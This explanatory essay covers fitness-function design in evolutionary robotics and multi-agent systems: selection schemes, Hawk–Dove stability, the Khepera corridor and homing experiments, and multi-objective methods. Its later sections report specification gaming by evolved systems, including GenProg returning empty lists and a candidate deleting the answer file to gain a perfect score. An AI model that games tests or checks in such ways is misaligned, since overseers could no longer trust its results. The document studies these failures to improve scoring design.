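# Fitness functions in evolved multi-agent systems: biased behaviour, premature convergence and unstable strategies

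## How agents are evolved, and three ways it can go wrong

Evolutionary algorithms are search methods based on natural selection. A program keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each one, makes altered copies of those that scored well, and repeats this over many generations. The candidates can be almost anything a computer can store and vary, from a timetable to a robot's control program.

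An agent is a robot or program that senses its surroundings and acts on them. A multi-agent system puts several agents in one environment, where they may help, hinder or ignore each other. To evolve such agents, a designer writes a fitness function, a rule that scores each candidate agent. The score determines how many offspring the candidate gets. The rule can be as short as "metres covered in one minute", but predicting what will evolve under it is much harder than writing it, especially when the agents affect each other's scores.

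### The evolutionary loop

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a legged robot. The designer wants it to walk steadily, and the fitness function measures how far it gets before it falls. Suppose a small neural network controls the legs, using a list of numbers, its weights, to turn sensor readings into motor commands. That list can serve as the robot's genome, the stored description that the computer uses to build an agent and copies with changes.

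The survey *Evolutionary robotics* describes the cycle that most of the field follows. The computer starts with a generation of random genomes. It builds a robot (real or simulated) from each one, puts the robot in its environment, lets it act for a while, and scores what it did. In the selection step, the computer picks parents by their scores. It then copies the parents' genomes with random changes to make the next generation. The cycle repeats until the run reaches its limit on trials or a robot passes a set score.

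The random changes come in two forms. Mutation alters individual entries in a genome, such as by nudging a few weights up or down. Recombination, or crossover, assembles a child's genome from pieces of two parents' genomes. Neither is directed at improving the robots, so many of the altered robots will walk worse than their parents. The population improves only because selection drops most of the failures and keeps the occasional gain.

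How selection turns scores into offspring matters more than one might expect. In proportional selection, an agent's chance of becoming a parent is its share of the total score:

p(i) = f(i) / [f(1) + f(2) + … + f(n)]

Here f(i) is the score of agent i, and n is the number of agents. If four agents score 1, 2, 3 and 4, the total is 10, so their chances of being picked in each draw are 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent. Many authors call this roulette-wheel selection, after a wheel whose slot widths are proportional to the agents' scores.

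Four spins of this wheel fill the next generation, and chance plays a large part. The best agent has 1.6 offspring on average, but each spin misses it with probability 0.6, so it has a 13 per cent chance of having none. On average, about 1.4 of the four agents leave no offspring. In *Calculating the Expected Loss of Diversity of Selection Schemes*, Motoki treats this share of unselected agents as a measure of selection pressure, or how strongly a higher score raises an agent's number of offspring.

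Proportional selection exerts less pressure when every score rises by the same amount. If each agent gains 10 points, so that the scores are 11, 12, 13 and 14, the wheel picks the agents 22, 24, 26 and 28 per cent of the time. The pressure has almost gone, although the differences between the scores haven't changed. Something similar happens late in a run, when all the agents are fairly good. In *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, Goldberg and Deb found that proportional selection maintains steady pressure less well than rank-based methods unless the designer rescales the scores.

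Tournament selection draws a few agents at random, makes the best of them a parent, and repeats the draw until there are enough parents. Truncation selection ranks the whole population and breeds only from a fixed top fraction, such as the best fifth. Both methods use only the order of the scores, so the extra 10 points would change nothing.

### Why designers hand the work to a score

The usual alternative is to write the agents' rules by hand, which is better for many systems. It fails when the designer cannot tell in advance what the rules should be. Tuyls and Nowé (2005) explain in *Evolutionary game theory and multi-agent reinforcement learning* that, in general, nobody can foresee every situation an agent will meet, especially among other agents.

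In robotics, the parts of the problem also depend on each other. *Evolutionary robotics* compares a dextrous hand with twenty independent ways of moving, which is very hard to control, with an elastic bag of grains attached to a vacuum pump, which can grip an object with hardly any control. A designer cannot write the rules for gripping before choosing a gripper, and cannot fairly judge a gripper without some rules for using it. Evolution avoids this problem by testing the whole robot at once. The designer only needs to be able to recognise a good result and put a number on it.

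A programmer who writes rules by hand specifies the agent's behaviour line by line, while a designer who evolves the agent specifies it only through the fitness score. The designer also chooses the robot's body, the test environment and the genome format, but those choices determine what can evolve. Only the score distinguishes wanted behaviour from unwanted behaviour within that range. If the designer also wants the robot not to scratch the floor, but leaves that out of the fitness function, nothing else in the loop will add that requirement.

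### When the score depends on other agents

If a controller makes a lone robot walk ten metres in a fixed test today, it will cover about ten metres in the same test a hundred generations later. With several agents, the same controller's score can change as the other agents evolve. In *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, Maynard Smith (1974) studied the same situation in animals, where the fitness of one type depends on which other types are present and how common they are.

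The Hawk–Dove game, which Maynard Smith and George Price analysed in 1973, illustrates this. In the rules given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), two animals meet over a resource. A Hawk fights until it is injured or its opponent backs down. A Dove retreats as soon as its opponent attacks, and two Doves share the resource. If the resource is worth 2 points and an injury loses an animal 4, two Hawks average −1 each, because each is equally likely to win the resource or be injured. A Hawk that meets a Dove gets 2 and the Dove gets 0. Two Doves get 1 each.

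Whether Hawks or Doves score higher depends on the mix of the two in the population. A lone Hawk among Doves scores 2 while everyone else scores 1, so Hawks multiply, but a lone Dove among Hawks scores 0 while everyone else averages −1, so Doves multiply. Each strategy loses its advantage as it spreads, and with these numbers both average half a point per meeting when half the population plays Hawk.

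In coevolution, an agent's score depends on other evolving agents, whether rivals or teammates. *Codynamic Fitness Landscapes of Coevolutionary Minimal Substrates* (2014) separates two quantities that are the same for the lone robot. The designer wants to raise objective fitness, the agent's quality by a fixed standard. Selection acts instead on subjective fitness, the agent's score against the particular agents it met. An unchanged agent's subjective fitness can fall merely because its opponents have improved.

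The score is also noisy because an agent usually meets only some of the others. *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (2025) describes it as an estimate from a sample of a population that is itself evolving. The handbook chapter *Coevolutionary Principles* adds that designers often turn to coevolution because they have no function to measure quality directly, so they lack an explicit way to tell whether a run is making progress.

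Switching to reinforcement learning does not remove the problem. In this method, a single agent adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives, and some versions provably reach the best strategy in a suitable fixed environment. Tuyls and Nowé point out that those guarantees no longer hold once the reward depends on what other agents do.

### Nash equilibrium and evolutionary stability

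In game theory, the standard resting point for a moving target is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own. Every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one Nash equilibrium if players may mix, which means choosing among their strategies at random with fixed probabilities.

Nash equilibrium is too weak a test of stability for an evolving population, as a small game in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. Two players who both choose strategy A get 2 points each, and any other pairing gives both players 1. If everyone plays B, everyone scores 1, and a lone mutant that plays A also scores 1. Nobody gains by switching, so "everyone plays B" is a Nash equilibrium. But nothing removes the mutant, and once two A-players meet, they score 2 each and A spreads through the whole population.

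Maynard Smith's concept of an evolutionarily stable strategy closes this gap. Such a strategy, once nearly everyone uses it, cannot be displaced by any rare alternative. Write E(S, M) for the score of an agent that plays S against an opponent that plays M. Then S is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy M, one of these two conditions holds:

1. E(S, S) > E(M, S)
2. E(S, S) = E(M, S) and E(S, M) > E(M, M)

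In words, either the established strategy does better against itself than the mutant does against it, or the two tie there and the established strategy does better against the mutant than the mutant does against its own kind. The order of the conditions follows from how rare the mutants are. If they make up a small fraction ε of the population, the two kinds of agent score on average

S-players: (1 − ε) E(S, S) + ε E(S, M)

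M-players: (1 − ε) E(M, S) + ε E(M, M)

Almost every meeting is with an S-player, so the first terms determine which strategy does better. The rare meetings with mutants matter only if the first terms are equal. In the small game above, B ties with A in the first terms and loses in the second, 1 to 2.

Hawk–Dove does have an evolutionarily stable strategy, which is to play Hawk half the time. Against an opponent who does that, Hawk, Dove and the even mixture all average half a point, so the second condition determines whether the mixture is stable. The mixture averages −0.5 against a pure Hawk, where a second Hawk would get −1, and 1.5 against a pure Dove, where a second Dove would get 1. It meets the condition in both cases, and also against any other mixture.

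A stable strategy can leave a population worse off than an unstable one. A population of Doves would average one point per meeting, twice what the stable mixture earns, but Hawks would spread as soon as one appeared. Maynard Smith found a more extreme case in contests won by the animal willing to display longer. The stable strategy is to persist for a random and very variable time, and the average net gain is zero because animals lose as much by displaying as they gain by winning. The group would do best if all its contests were very short.

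A game may have several stable strategies, in which case the population's starting mix decides which one it reaches, or it may have none. In rock-paper-scissors, the only candidate is to play all three moves equally often. Rock ties with that mixture, and the mixture does no better against rock than rock does against itself, so the mixture fails the second condition. Maynard Smith reports a computer simulation in which a population playing a three-strategy game with no stable strategy cycled and never reached an equilibrium. He adds that every game he regarded as a model of a real biological process had so far turned out to have at least one stable strategy, so cycling is worth checking for but shouldn't be assumed.

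The definition assumes a large population and few mutants, so it should be applied to evolved robots with caution. In a population of twenty agents, an unlucky round of selection can reduce the number using even a stable strategy, just as the roulette wheel sometimes passes over the best of four.

### Three failures that need different cures

A biased fitness function, premature convergence and a lack of stability are separate faults, although Ivanov and Palamas (2022) mention them close together in *Collective Adaptation in Multi-Agent Systems*.

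Misspecification is a gap between what the fitness function rewards and what the designer wants. If a delivery robot's score counts the parcels it picks up, the robot can score very well by repeatedly dropping and lifting the same parcel.

Premature convergence is a loss of variety in a population before it has found a good solution. If the first robot to cover any distance does so by shuffling, its descendants may fill the population before any robot strides. Shuffling is then a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves, although better ones exist. Recombination helps little at this stage, because swapping pieces between two near-identical shufflers produces another shuffler.

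The third fault is the lack of a stable joint strategy. If guards watch the front door, selection favours burglars who use the back. It then favours guards who watch the back, and soon the front door is the better way in again.

Fixing one of these problems doesn't necessarily fix the others. A designer who wants only distance, and scores only distance, can still end up with shufflers. Keeping the population more varied helps prevent shuffling, but it doesn't correct the delivery robot's score, and a wider search may well find the parcel trick sooner. Stability doesn't help either if the stable strategy is a bad one, as it is for the displaying animals.

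The three failures also have different symptoms, though not always clearly so. When the fitness function is misspecified, the scores are excellent, and somebody has to watch the robots to see that anything is wrong. Premature convergence leaves a population of near-copies whose scores have stopped rising, but a finished run looks the same. If some new runs from other random genomes reach higher scores, the first run converged too early. *Evolutionary robotics* insists on repeated runs in any case, since a result seen once proves only that it is possible. With the guards and burglars, the average scores on both sides might stay level for a thousand generations while their strategies keep changing.

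## A robot in a corridor: what each term of the score produces

The effect of each part of a fitness function is easier to see with a single robot in a fixed environment, because no other agent can change the score. Floreano and Mondada (1994, *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*) evolved a controller for one such robot. They ran every trial on the physical machine, when most work of this kind was done in simulation.

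The robot was a Khepera, a round machine 55 mm across with two wheels that could each turn in either direction. It had eight infrared sensors that detected nearby objects, six on one side and two on the other. It drove around a looping corridor, 8 to 12 cm wide, in a box of about 80 by 50 cm. A small neural network turned the eight sensor readings into two wheel speeds. The network's outputs also fed back into it at the next step, so the robot's response could depend on what it had just done.

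A population of 80 genomes shared this one robot, and each controlled it for 80 actions of 300 milliseconds, or 24 seconds. The computer then ran the wheels at random speeds for five seconds so that the next genome would not inherit a good or bad starting place. One generation therefore took just under 39 minutes, which matches the paper's figure, and a run of 100 generations took about 65 hours.

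### Three terms multiplied together

The fitness function was

Φ = V(1 − √Δv)(1 − i)

Each quantity runs from 0 to 1. V is the average speed of the two wheels, whatever their direction. Δv is the difference between the wheels' speeds, taking direction into account. The last quantity, i, is the reading of the most active infrared sensor, which rises as the robot nears a wall. The three terms reward speed, straight driving and distance from obstacles. The computer calculated Φ at every action and averaged it over the trial.

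A robot that drives fairly straight with V = 0.6, Δv = 0.04 and i = 0.3 scores 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.34. The square root heavily penalises slight curves. A difference of 0.04 between the wheels lowers the score by 20%, compared with 4% without the root.

Suppose the robot spins on the spot at full speed, with one wheel running forwards and the other backwards. V and Δv are both 1, so the middle term reduces the score to 0. Without that term, the robot would get almost the maximum score in open space. The term is necessary because V measures how fast the wheels turn, not how fast the robot travels.

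Multiplying the terms also matters. If the score were their plain average, the spinning robot would get (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67, and a robot parked in open space would get the same. The robot driving down the corridor would get 0.70, so selection would barely favour it over the other two.

In the first generations, most robots rotated on the spot. The best ones crept forward in a straight line at about 2 mm/s, though the motors could reach 80 mm/s. Their scores were tiny but above zero, which was enough for selection to work on. By about generation 50, the best robots drove smoothly round the whole loop without touching the walls, and after that only their speed improved. Floreano and Mondada got the same result in many runs. The evolved controllers also coped with new rooms, new objects and other Khepera bodies whose sensors differed slightly.

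The evolved robots were compared with a standard hand-designed controller that steers away from whichever side senses an obstacle. That controller stalls when a wall is directly ahead, because the signals from the two sides cancel out. The best evolved robots never got stuck this way, because of the feedback in their networks.

### A cruising speed and a front

Φ rises with speed if nothing else changes, yet the best robots never exceeded 48 mm/s, even in clear stretches and even when Floreano and Mondada continued a run to generation 200. They attribute this to slow sensor updates and the narrow corridor. The network received new readings only every 300 milliseconds, in which time the robot covers about 14 mm at 48 mm/s and would cover 24 mm at full speed. The narrowest parts of the corridor left only 25 mm of clearance, counting both sides together, so a faster robot would often have hit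 a wall before detecting it.

The robots also evolved a preferred direction of travel. Their bodies were round and their wheels worked equally well both ways, so the formula favoured neither direction, but in every run the population soon settled on driving with the six-sensor side first. Robots that drove the other way had only two sensors facing forwards, so they got stuck in corners and soon disappeared from the population.

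A designer who looked only at Φ would have predicted neither habit, expecting instead a top speed of 80 mm/s and no preferred direction. The explanations are plausible, but the paper reports no run with faster sensors or a wider corridor, which would have tested them directly. The next experiment gives them some indirect support.

### Removing a term and adding a battery

In 1996 Floreano and Mondada, in *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, lifted one of the constraints. They dropped the term for straight driving, which left

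Φ = V(1 − i)

As they point out, a robot could score reasonably well on this formula by spinning far from the walls. But they also moved the robot to an open arena of 40 by 45 cm and gave it a simulated battery that lasted 50 actions, or about 20 seconds. A black patch in one corner, under a small tower of lamps, recharged the battery instantly. A trial ended when the battery ran out or after 150 actions, and the computer divided the total score by 150 in either case.

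That division changed which behaviour scored highest. A robot spinning in the middle of the arena could collect at most 50 points before its battery died, for a score of 0.33. A robot that kept returning to the charger could go on scoring for three times as long. The formula has no term for the charger, and the robot scored nothing while it was on the black patch, but it still had to recharge to get a high score.

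After 240 generations and ten days, the best robot was again driving more or less straight, although no term rewarded that any more. It crossed the arena in long runs and returned to the charger with about a tenth of its battery left, less than two seconds before it would have run out. When Floreano and Mondada started it from four places equally far from the charger, it avoided the charger if its battery was full and drove straight there if the battery was nearly empty.

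This robot drove at nearly full speed most of the time, and mostly backwards. Its network updated even more slowly than the 1994 robot's, so the narrow corridor seems to have caused the 1994 robot's lower cruising speed. The comparison doesn't isolate the corridor's effect, though, because the network and the score also differed.

The robot failed to find the charger from a few starting positions. When Floreano and Mondada put obstacles in the arena, a run of almost 1,000 hours produced robots that could reach the charger only from very few places.

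They present the experiment as a move from a detailed score to a general criterion of survival. The formula did lose a term, but they also added a charger, a light to mark it, and sensors for light, floor colour and battery level. Much of what the designers knew about the task went into the robot and its surroundings instead of the score.

### Two ways to compare fitness functions

In *Evolutionary Robots with On-line Self-Organization and Behavioral Fitness*, Floreano and Urzelai proposed fitness space, a framework that places a fitness function on three scales.

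The first scale runs from functional to behavioural. A functional score for a walking robot might measure the rhythm of the signals to its legs, while a behavioural score might measure how far it walks. The functional score requires the designer to know the right rhythm in advance, and it would miss faults elsewhere in the machine, such as a worn wheel that makes a wheeled robot veer. A behavioural score lets evolution work around such faults, but the robot may end up crawling instead of walking.

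The second scale runs from external to internal. An external score needs equipment that the robot doesn't carry, such as an overhead camera, while an internal score uses only what the robot can measure itself. The corridor score was internal, so the robot could compute it without outside equipment for days at a time. An internal score also needed the middle term to stop the robot from scoring well by spinning in place. A score based on distance travelled, as tracked by a camera, would have been zero for a spinning robot without that term.

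The third scale, from explicit to implicit, concerns how many requirements the designer imposes. Floreano and Urzelai use the number of terms in the score as a rough guide. They prefer scores that are behavioural, internal and implicit, but admit that these give less control over the result. For example, a walking robot scored only on motor activity and on keeping its belly off the floor might dance without getting anywhere.

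*Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics* (Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis, 2008) sorts fitness functions by how much the designer must already know about the solution.

| Class | What earns a high score | Prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Matching recorded examples of correct responses | Very high |
| Behavioural | Acting in particular ways, such as turning when a front sensor is active | High |
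| Functional incremental | A simple skill at first, then harder ones | Moderate to high |
| Tailored | A mixture of acting in particular ways and making progress on the task | Moderate |
| Environmental incremental | Success in surroundings that become harder | Moderate |
| Competitive | Doing well against other evolving robots | Very low to moderate |
| Aggregate | Completing the task, by whatever means | Very low |

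Nelson and colleagues use "behavioural" differently, for a score that measures only how a robot acts, not what it achieves. Distance walked is behavioural in fitness space but closer to their aggregate class.

Nelson and colleagues put both Khepera scores in the behavioural class. The homing experiment's formula belongs there even though it has only two terms, because both reward a way of driving and neither measures whether the robot reached the charger. They acknowledge that the classification leaves out whatever knowledge the designer built into the sensors and the arena. Designers may therefore have given evolution very different amounts of help in two experiments of the same class.

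### Too much guidance or too little

A detailed score tends to produce the solution the designer already had in mind. Nelson and colleagues describe an eight-legged robot that Jakobi evolved in 1998 to walk around without hitting things. The score covered four cases, rewarding the robot for walking forwards when the way was clear, turning one way or the other when a side sensor detected an object, and backing up when the bumper touched something. The leg movements still had to evolve, but a better way of avoiding obstacles could not, because any robot that tried one would have scored lower. Nelson and colleagues conclude that the designer had programmed the robot "in a roundabout way".

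An aggregate score doesn't specify how the robot should do the task, but it may give the early generations nothing to select on. Suppose a robot must find objects and carry them to a nest, and its score is the number of objects in the nest at the end. A robot with random network weights will probably bump along a wall or go round in circles. If every robot in the first generation scores zero, selection can't favour any of them and the genomes drift at random, which is known as the bootstrap problem. If one random genome in 10,000 could deliver an object by luck, a first generation of 100 would have only about a 1 per cent chance of containing one.

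Sparse scores sometimes work. In an experiment by Floreano and Urzelai, a Khepera robot had to drive over a patch of floor to switch on a lamp, then cross the arena and stay beneath it. The score was the share of the trial that the robot spent under the lit lamp, with no credit for finding the switch. Robots with fixed network weights still reached about 0.5, and robots that evolved rules for adjusting their weights as they drove reached 0.6. The arena was small, and a robot that merely looped around it had some chance of crossing both places. In a third version, all the connections into a unit had to have the same strength, and the scores stayed at zero throughout, which Floreano and Urzelai attribute to that restriction. But nobody could have told from the zeros alone whether the robots were close to succeeding or had no chance.

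Adding terms doesn't always help. Floreano and Urzelai warn that every extra term raises the question of how to weight it, may create more local optima, and can even cause the bootstrap problem by making the task too hard for a random population. For example, when the terms are multiplied, a robot that scores zero on one gets no credit for the others. The corridor experiment avoided this problem only because a few of the first robots happened to creep forward.

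Another remedy is to start with an easier task. In a 1994 experiment that Nelson and colleagues summarise, Harvey and colleagues evolved a camera-guided robot to approach a triangle and avoid a rectangle. For the first 20 generations they rewarded it for getting away from the wall opposite the target. For the next 20 they rewarded it for approaching a single target, and in the last 20 it had to tell the two shapes apart. But the designer must now plan a sequence of tasks as well as a score. If the sequence is a bad one, the score can rise while the robot's behaviour gets further from the goal. This is the problem of deception, which a later case covers.

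As a compromise, Nelson and colleagues suggest using a tailored score until the robots can do the task badly, then switching to one that counts only success and having the robots compete against each other so that the task keeps getting harder. They argue that really complex behaviour will require some form of aggregate score, since a more detailed one mostly refines strategies people have already thought of.

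### Five robots that must move and stay together

The corridor robot had to balance speed against safety, but it could do so alone. In a group, one robot's success at a task can depend on where the others are. In *Enhancing Aggregation in Locomotor Multi-Agent Systems*, Pagliuca and Vitanza had five simulated four-legged robots try to gather while walking. The robots learned to walk well but did not gather at all.

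A year later, Pagliuca, Trivisano and Vitanza tried to fix the score in *How to Evolve Aggregation in Robotic Multi-Agent Systems*. They thought the old score had failed partly because its terms for walking and gathering differed so much in size. Walking is also easier to evolve, since a robot can walk whatever its teammates do. They wrote a new reward for gathering and tested it first on five wheeled robots whose only task was to gather. The robots formed a compact group near the middle of their arena.

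In the first half of the walking robots' evolution, the score rewarded progress and penalised wasted effort and overstretched joints. In the second half, the score added the gathering reward and cut the weight on progress to 0.1. Some reward for progress remained because robots that learn a second skill may lose the first. Each robot also had a camera that could detect teammates up to 8 metres away.

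The average score rose from about 1,655 just before the switch to about 4,445 at the end, but these figures can't be compared directly because the formula changed in between. The robots' positions were less encouraging. On average over ten runs, the group spread out during a trial, and in most cases it finished in much the same cross shape as it started. The two most cohesive runs ended with less than half the average spread, so the task wasn't impossible.

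Pagliuca and colleagues blame a conflict between the two objectives. Some robots evolved a fast gait like a horse's gallop, which earned a lot for progress but made it harder to stay together. The shape of the gathering reward may have contributed as well. For each robot it is

D = 7 exp(−g² / 64)

where g is the average amount, in metres, by which the robot's distances from its teammates miss a target of 1.5 metres. A robot that is off by 4 metres already gets 78 per cent of the maximum, and one that is off by 2 metres gets 94 per cent. Closing up the group therefore adds rather little. Pagliuca and colleagues chose this curve because it slopes gently. A steep one would give widely scattered robots almost no reward for moving a little closer, which is the bootstrap problem again.

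### Keeping the objectives separate

When a score adds its terms, a high value in one can make up for a low value in another. The weights determine by how much, and the designer has to choose them before seeing what the robots can do. Trianni and López-Ibáñez (2015), in *Advantages of Task-Specific Multi-Objective Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, argue for postponing that choice.

In the multi-objective methods they recommend, each robot has a separate score for each objective. One robot dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The robots that no other robot dominates form the Pareto front, the set of best available trade-offs. The evolutionary algorithm searches for as much of this front as possible, and the designer picks a robot from the results.

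A weighted sum can miss part of the Pareto front whatever weights are used. Suppose one group of robots scores 10 for walking and 0 for gathering, a second scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 for each. No group dominates another, and only the third does both tasks. If the weights add up to 1, the third group always totals 4, while the better of the other two totals at least 5. The third group therefore never has the highest total, although the designer would probably want it.

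Trianni and López-Ibáñez concede that this limitation may rarely matter in robotics, where the front often has a shape that weighted sums can handle. They also cite an earlier comparison in which a robot had to guard another robot while collecting objects. The two approaches performed about equally well, although the weighted sum needed a separate run for each set of weights.

Their own simulations support separate objectives more clearly. In a looping-maze navigation task modelled on the early Khepera work, separate objectives produced a wider range of behaviours than the original single score and were more likely to produce the intended one. In a flocking task, they helped the search avoid local optima that the combined score had created. In a third task, robots earned nothing unless they processed objects together. Extra objectives gave selection something to act on in the early generations,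 which avoided the bootstrap problem.

*On the design of generalist strategies for swarms of simulated robots* (2015), another simulated swarm study, compared selection on one objective with selection on several in robots that had to divide up tasks. Selection on several objectives produced more generalists without requiring more computation.

Pagliuca and colleagues used a summed score, so it remains unclear whether separate objectives would have kept their five robots together. Separate objectives would at least have preserved both slow groups that stayed close and fast groups that scattered.

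## Creatures and programs that met the letter of the score

Lehman and colleagues used mailing lists for digital evolution researchers to collect first-hand accounts of misspecified fitness functions and other surprises. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes in 2018. In the anecdotes about misspecification, the fitness function left out something the designer had taken for granted.

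### Creatures that toppled and somersaulted

In work published in 1994, Karl Sims evolved creatures made of connected blocks in a simulated physical world. Each genome described both a body and the neural network that drove its joints, so a mutation could change a creature's shape as well as its movements. To get creatures that walked, Sims scored each one by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds.

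The evolved creatures were tall and stiff, and they fell over. A rigid pole 10 metres high that topples without slipping moves its centre about 5 metres sideways. Over ten seconds, that averages half a metre per second, and a taller pole averages more. Some creatures travelled farther by turning somersaults. A few changes to the size of a block can make a body taller, whereas walking needs limbs and several well-timed joints.

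Sims kept speed as the score but changed the trial. Before measuring speed, the simulator let each creature collapse, with no friction or muscle force, until its centre of mass stopped sinking. A tall creature was therefore already on the ground when measurement began, so its height didn't raise its score. After this change, creatures evolved that shuffled, crawled or pulled themselves along like inchworms.

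Peter Krčah later bred similar creatures to jump. The first score was the greatest height a creature's centre of gravity reached during the test. This usually produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground. Occasionally it produced a tall tower that never moved but scored well because its centre of gravity was already high.

Krčah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that was lowest at the start of the test, so a motionless tower would score zero. In the next experiments, some extremely tall creatures seemed to jump nearly ten times as high as before, but when Krčah watched them, they weren't jumping. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. Since the foot had been the lowest block at the start, a longer pole meant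 a higher score.

Lehman and colleagues mention no third score. One possibility is the height of the creature's lowest block at each moment, which stays at zero while any part of the creature touches the ground. But a tall creature might still score well by quickly pulling up its leg and letting the rest of its body drop.

### A sorting program that returned nothing

GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to their code. The user supplies a set of tests, and each changed version's score depends on how many it passes. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a program that sometimes failed to sort lists of numbers. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

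A correct sorting program must return the same items it received, in order. The tests checked only the order, so a program that returned an empty list could pass. Weimer (2013) reports in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* that more tests led to a better repair. Even one test that expects 3, 1, 2 to come back as 1, 2, 3 would rule out the empty list.

Weimer, one of GenProg's developers, describes several similar cases. A small web server had a security hole in the code that accepted data from users, and GenProg closed the hole by removing the server's ability to accept data. The five existing tests for normal behaviour didn't catch this, but GenProg produced a good repair after a sixth was added. In another experiment, each program was scored by comparing its output with a file of correct answers. One candidate deleted the file, and because of how the comparison handled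 missing files, every candidate got a perfect score. Weimer recommends checking whether each test could be passed by a program that is empty, loops forever or always crashes.

### Faults in the score and faults in the simulator

Sims's falling creatures obeyed the laws of physics, and a real tower would topple in much the same way. Some of Sims's swimming creatures did not. The simulator at first used Euler's method, which advances time in small steps and treats speeds and forces as constant within each step. This works well for slow movements but can add energy to fast ones. For a part vibrating on a spring, each step multiplies the energy by

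1 + (ωh)²

where ω is the rate of vibration in radians per second and h is the length of the step in seconds. If ωh is 0.1, the part gains about 35 per cent in energy over thirty steps. If it vibrates three times as fast, it ends up with thirteen times the energy it started with. The swimmers evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and errors of this kind drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

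Sims wanted fast swimmers and the score rewarded speed, so the fault was in the simulator. The published version of the simulator used a more accurate method that estimates its own error and adjusts the time step accordingly.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) makes the same distinction for learning agents in general. A designer can usually correct a flawed score by changing what earns reward, while a flawed environment needs bug fixes or explicit constraints. The paper adds that the boundary is fuzzy, because the score and the environment define the task together. For example, the score for Sims's walkers gave too much credit for falling, but Sims solved the problem by changing how the trial began. The deleted answer file is just as hard to classify, because the designers could have changed the comparison or stopped programs from deleting files.

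### A lens more than 20 metres thick

Christian Gagné and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to design a system of lenses. An earlier study with a different kind of algorithm had identified two families of designs as probably the best possible. The evolved design outperformed them by a factor of two and met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

Any optical designer would have rejected that lens at a glance. A limit on thickness takes one line of code, but people seldom think to forbid a design that no colleague would propose. Lehman and colleagues conclude that fitness functions often leave out knowledge that experts hold without stating it.

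Marc Schoenauer had a similar experience when he used evolution to infer the layout of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions. The evolved layouts did very well on a score that was already standard in geology, but an expert dismissed them as chaotic piles of many-sided rocks. The score had presumably caused less trouble when geologists proposed the layouts, because they would not have suggested anything so odd.

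### Why selection finds the gaps

Any imperfect score makes the selected agents look better than they are. Write an agent's score as

M = G + ξ

where G is its true value to the designer and ξ is the error in the score. Suppose that G and ξ are independent and that both follow a normal distribution with mean zero and the same variance. If the designer knows only that an agent scored m, its expected true value is m/2. This follows from symmetry: nothing distinguishes the two parts of the sum, so each accounts for half of it on average.

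Suppose G and ξ each have a standard deviation of 1 and the designer breeds from the top fifth of the population. The selected agents score 1.98 on average, but their true value averages only 0.99. Selecting directly on true value would have given 1.40, so selection still works, at about 71 per cent of its full strength. In general, the real share of a selected agent's score is

var(G) / [var(G) + var(ξ)]

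The share of the score that reflects true value, G, shrinks as the agents become more alike in G. If the variance of G falls to a quarter of the error's variance, that share is only a fifth.

Some errors in a fitness score come from luck, such as a good starting position, and offspring don't inherit them. But a creature's height is in its genome, so its offspring inherit the advantage, and selection can increase it in every generation.

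These are cases of Goodhart's law, which *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) quotes in its popular form, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people rely on it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the term "regressional Goodhart" for the loss caused by an imperfect correlation between score and goal, as in the calculation above. Extremal Goodhart occurs when the search moves outside the range where the correlation held. For example, speed over the ground is a fair measure of walking among low, compact creatures, but it mostly measures height among tower-shaped ones.

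How much harm this does depends on how the errors are distributed. With normally distributed errors like those above, stricter selection still raises true value. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* shows that if very large errors are much more common than very large true values, a higher score among the top scorers can go with a lower true value.

The result also changes if the errors depend on true value. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) gives an example in which only agents of middling true value have errors in their scores, and those errors average zero but vary widely. As selection gets stricter, the chosen agents' average true value falls back to the population average, so very strict selection gives no improvement. Sims's towers were similar, since the bodies with the most inflated scores were useless for walking.

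A single rare exploit can also take over a population. Suppose it scores ten times as much as any other behaviour, and the designer uses proportional selection. If a share x of the population has the exploit, its expected share in the next generation is

10x / (1 + 9x)

One agent with the exploit makes up 0.3 per cent of a population of 300. If all its descendants keep the exploit, that share grows to about 3 per cent after one generation, 25 per cent after two, 77 per cent after three and 97 per cent after four. The first agent has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of leaving no offspring.

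A rarer exploit takes longer to appear but spreads just as quickly once it does. Sims typically used populations of 300 for 50 to 100 generations, so a long run tested about 30,000 creatures. If one new genome in 10,000 contained an exploit, such a run would have a 95 per cent chance of producing it. An exploit a hundred times rarer would appear in only about 3 per cent of such runs.

### Whether patching the score is enough

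Lehman and colleagues' collection shows that fitness functions fail in this way in more than one simulator and more than one kind of task. It cannot show how often they fail, because the researchers asked for surprising stories and chose the best, which left out ordinary runs. The 32 anecdotes also include useful inventions and resemblances to living things, which aren't failures.

Lehman and colleagues' collection can't show whether designers usually notice and patch such faults, because it could only include exploits that somebody noticed. It does report that GenProg's developers eventually stopped all the GenProg exploits it describes and got properly repaired programs.

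Krčah's second failure is also a problem for this reply. A tenfold improvement is what a designer hopes to see after correcting a score, and anyone who looked only at the numbers would have reported much better jumpers. The correction also created the new loophole, since the first score gave no special credit for lifting the foot.

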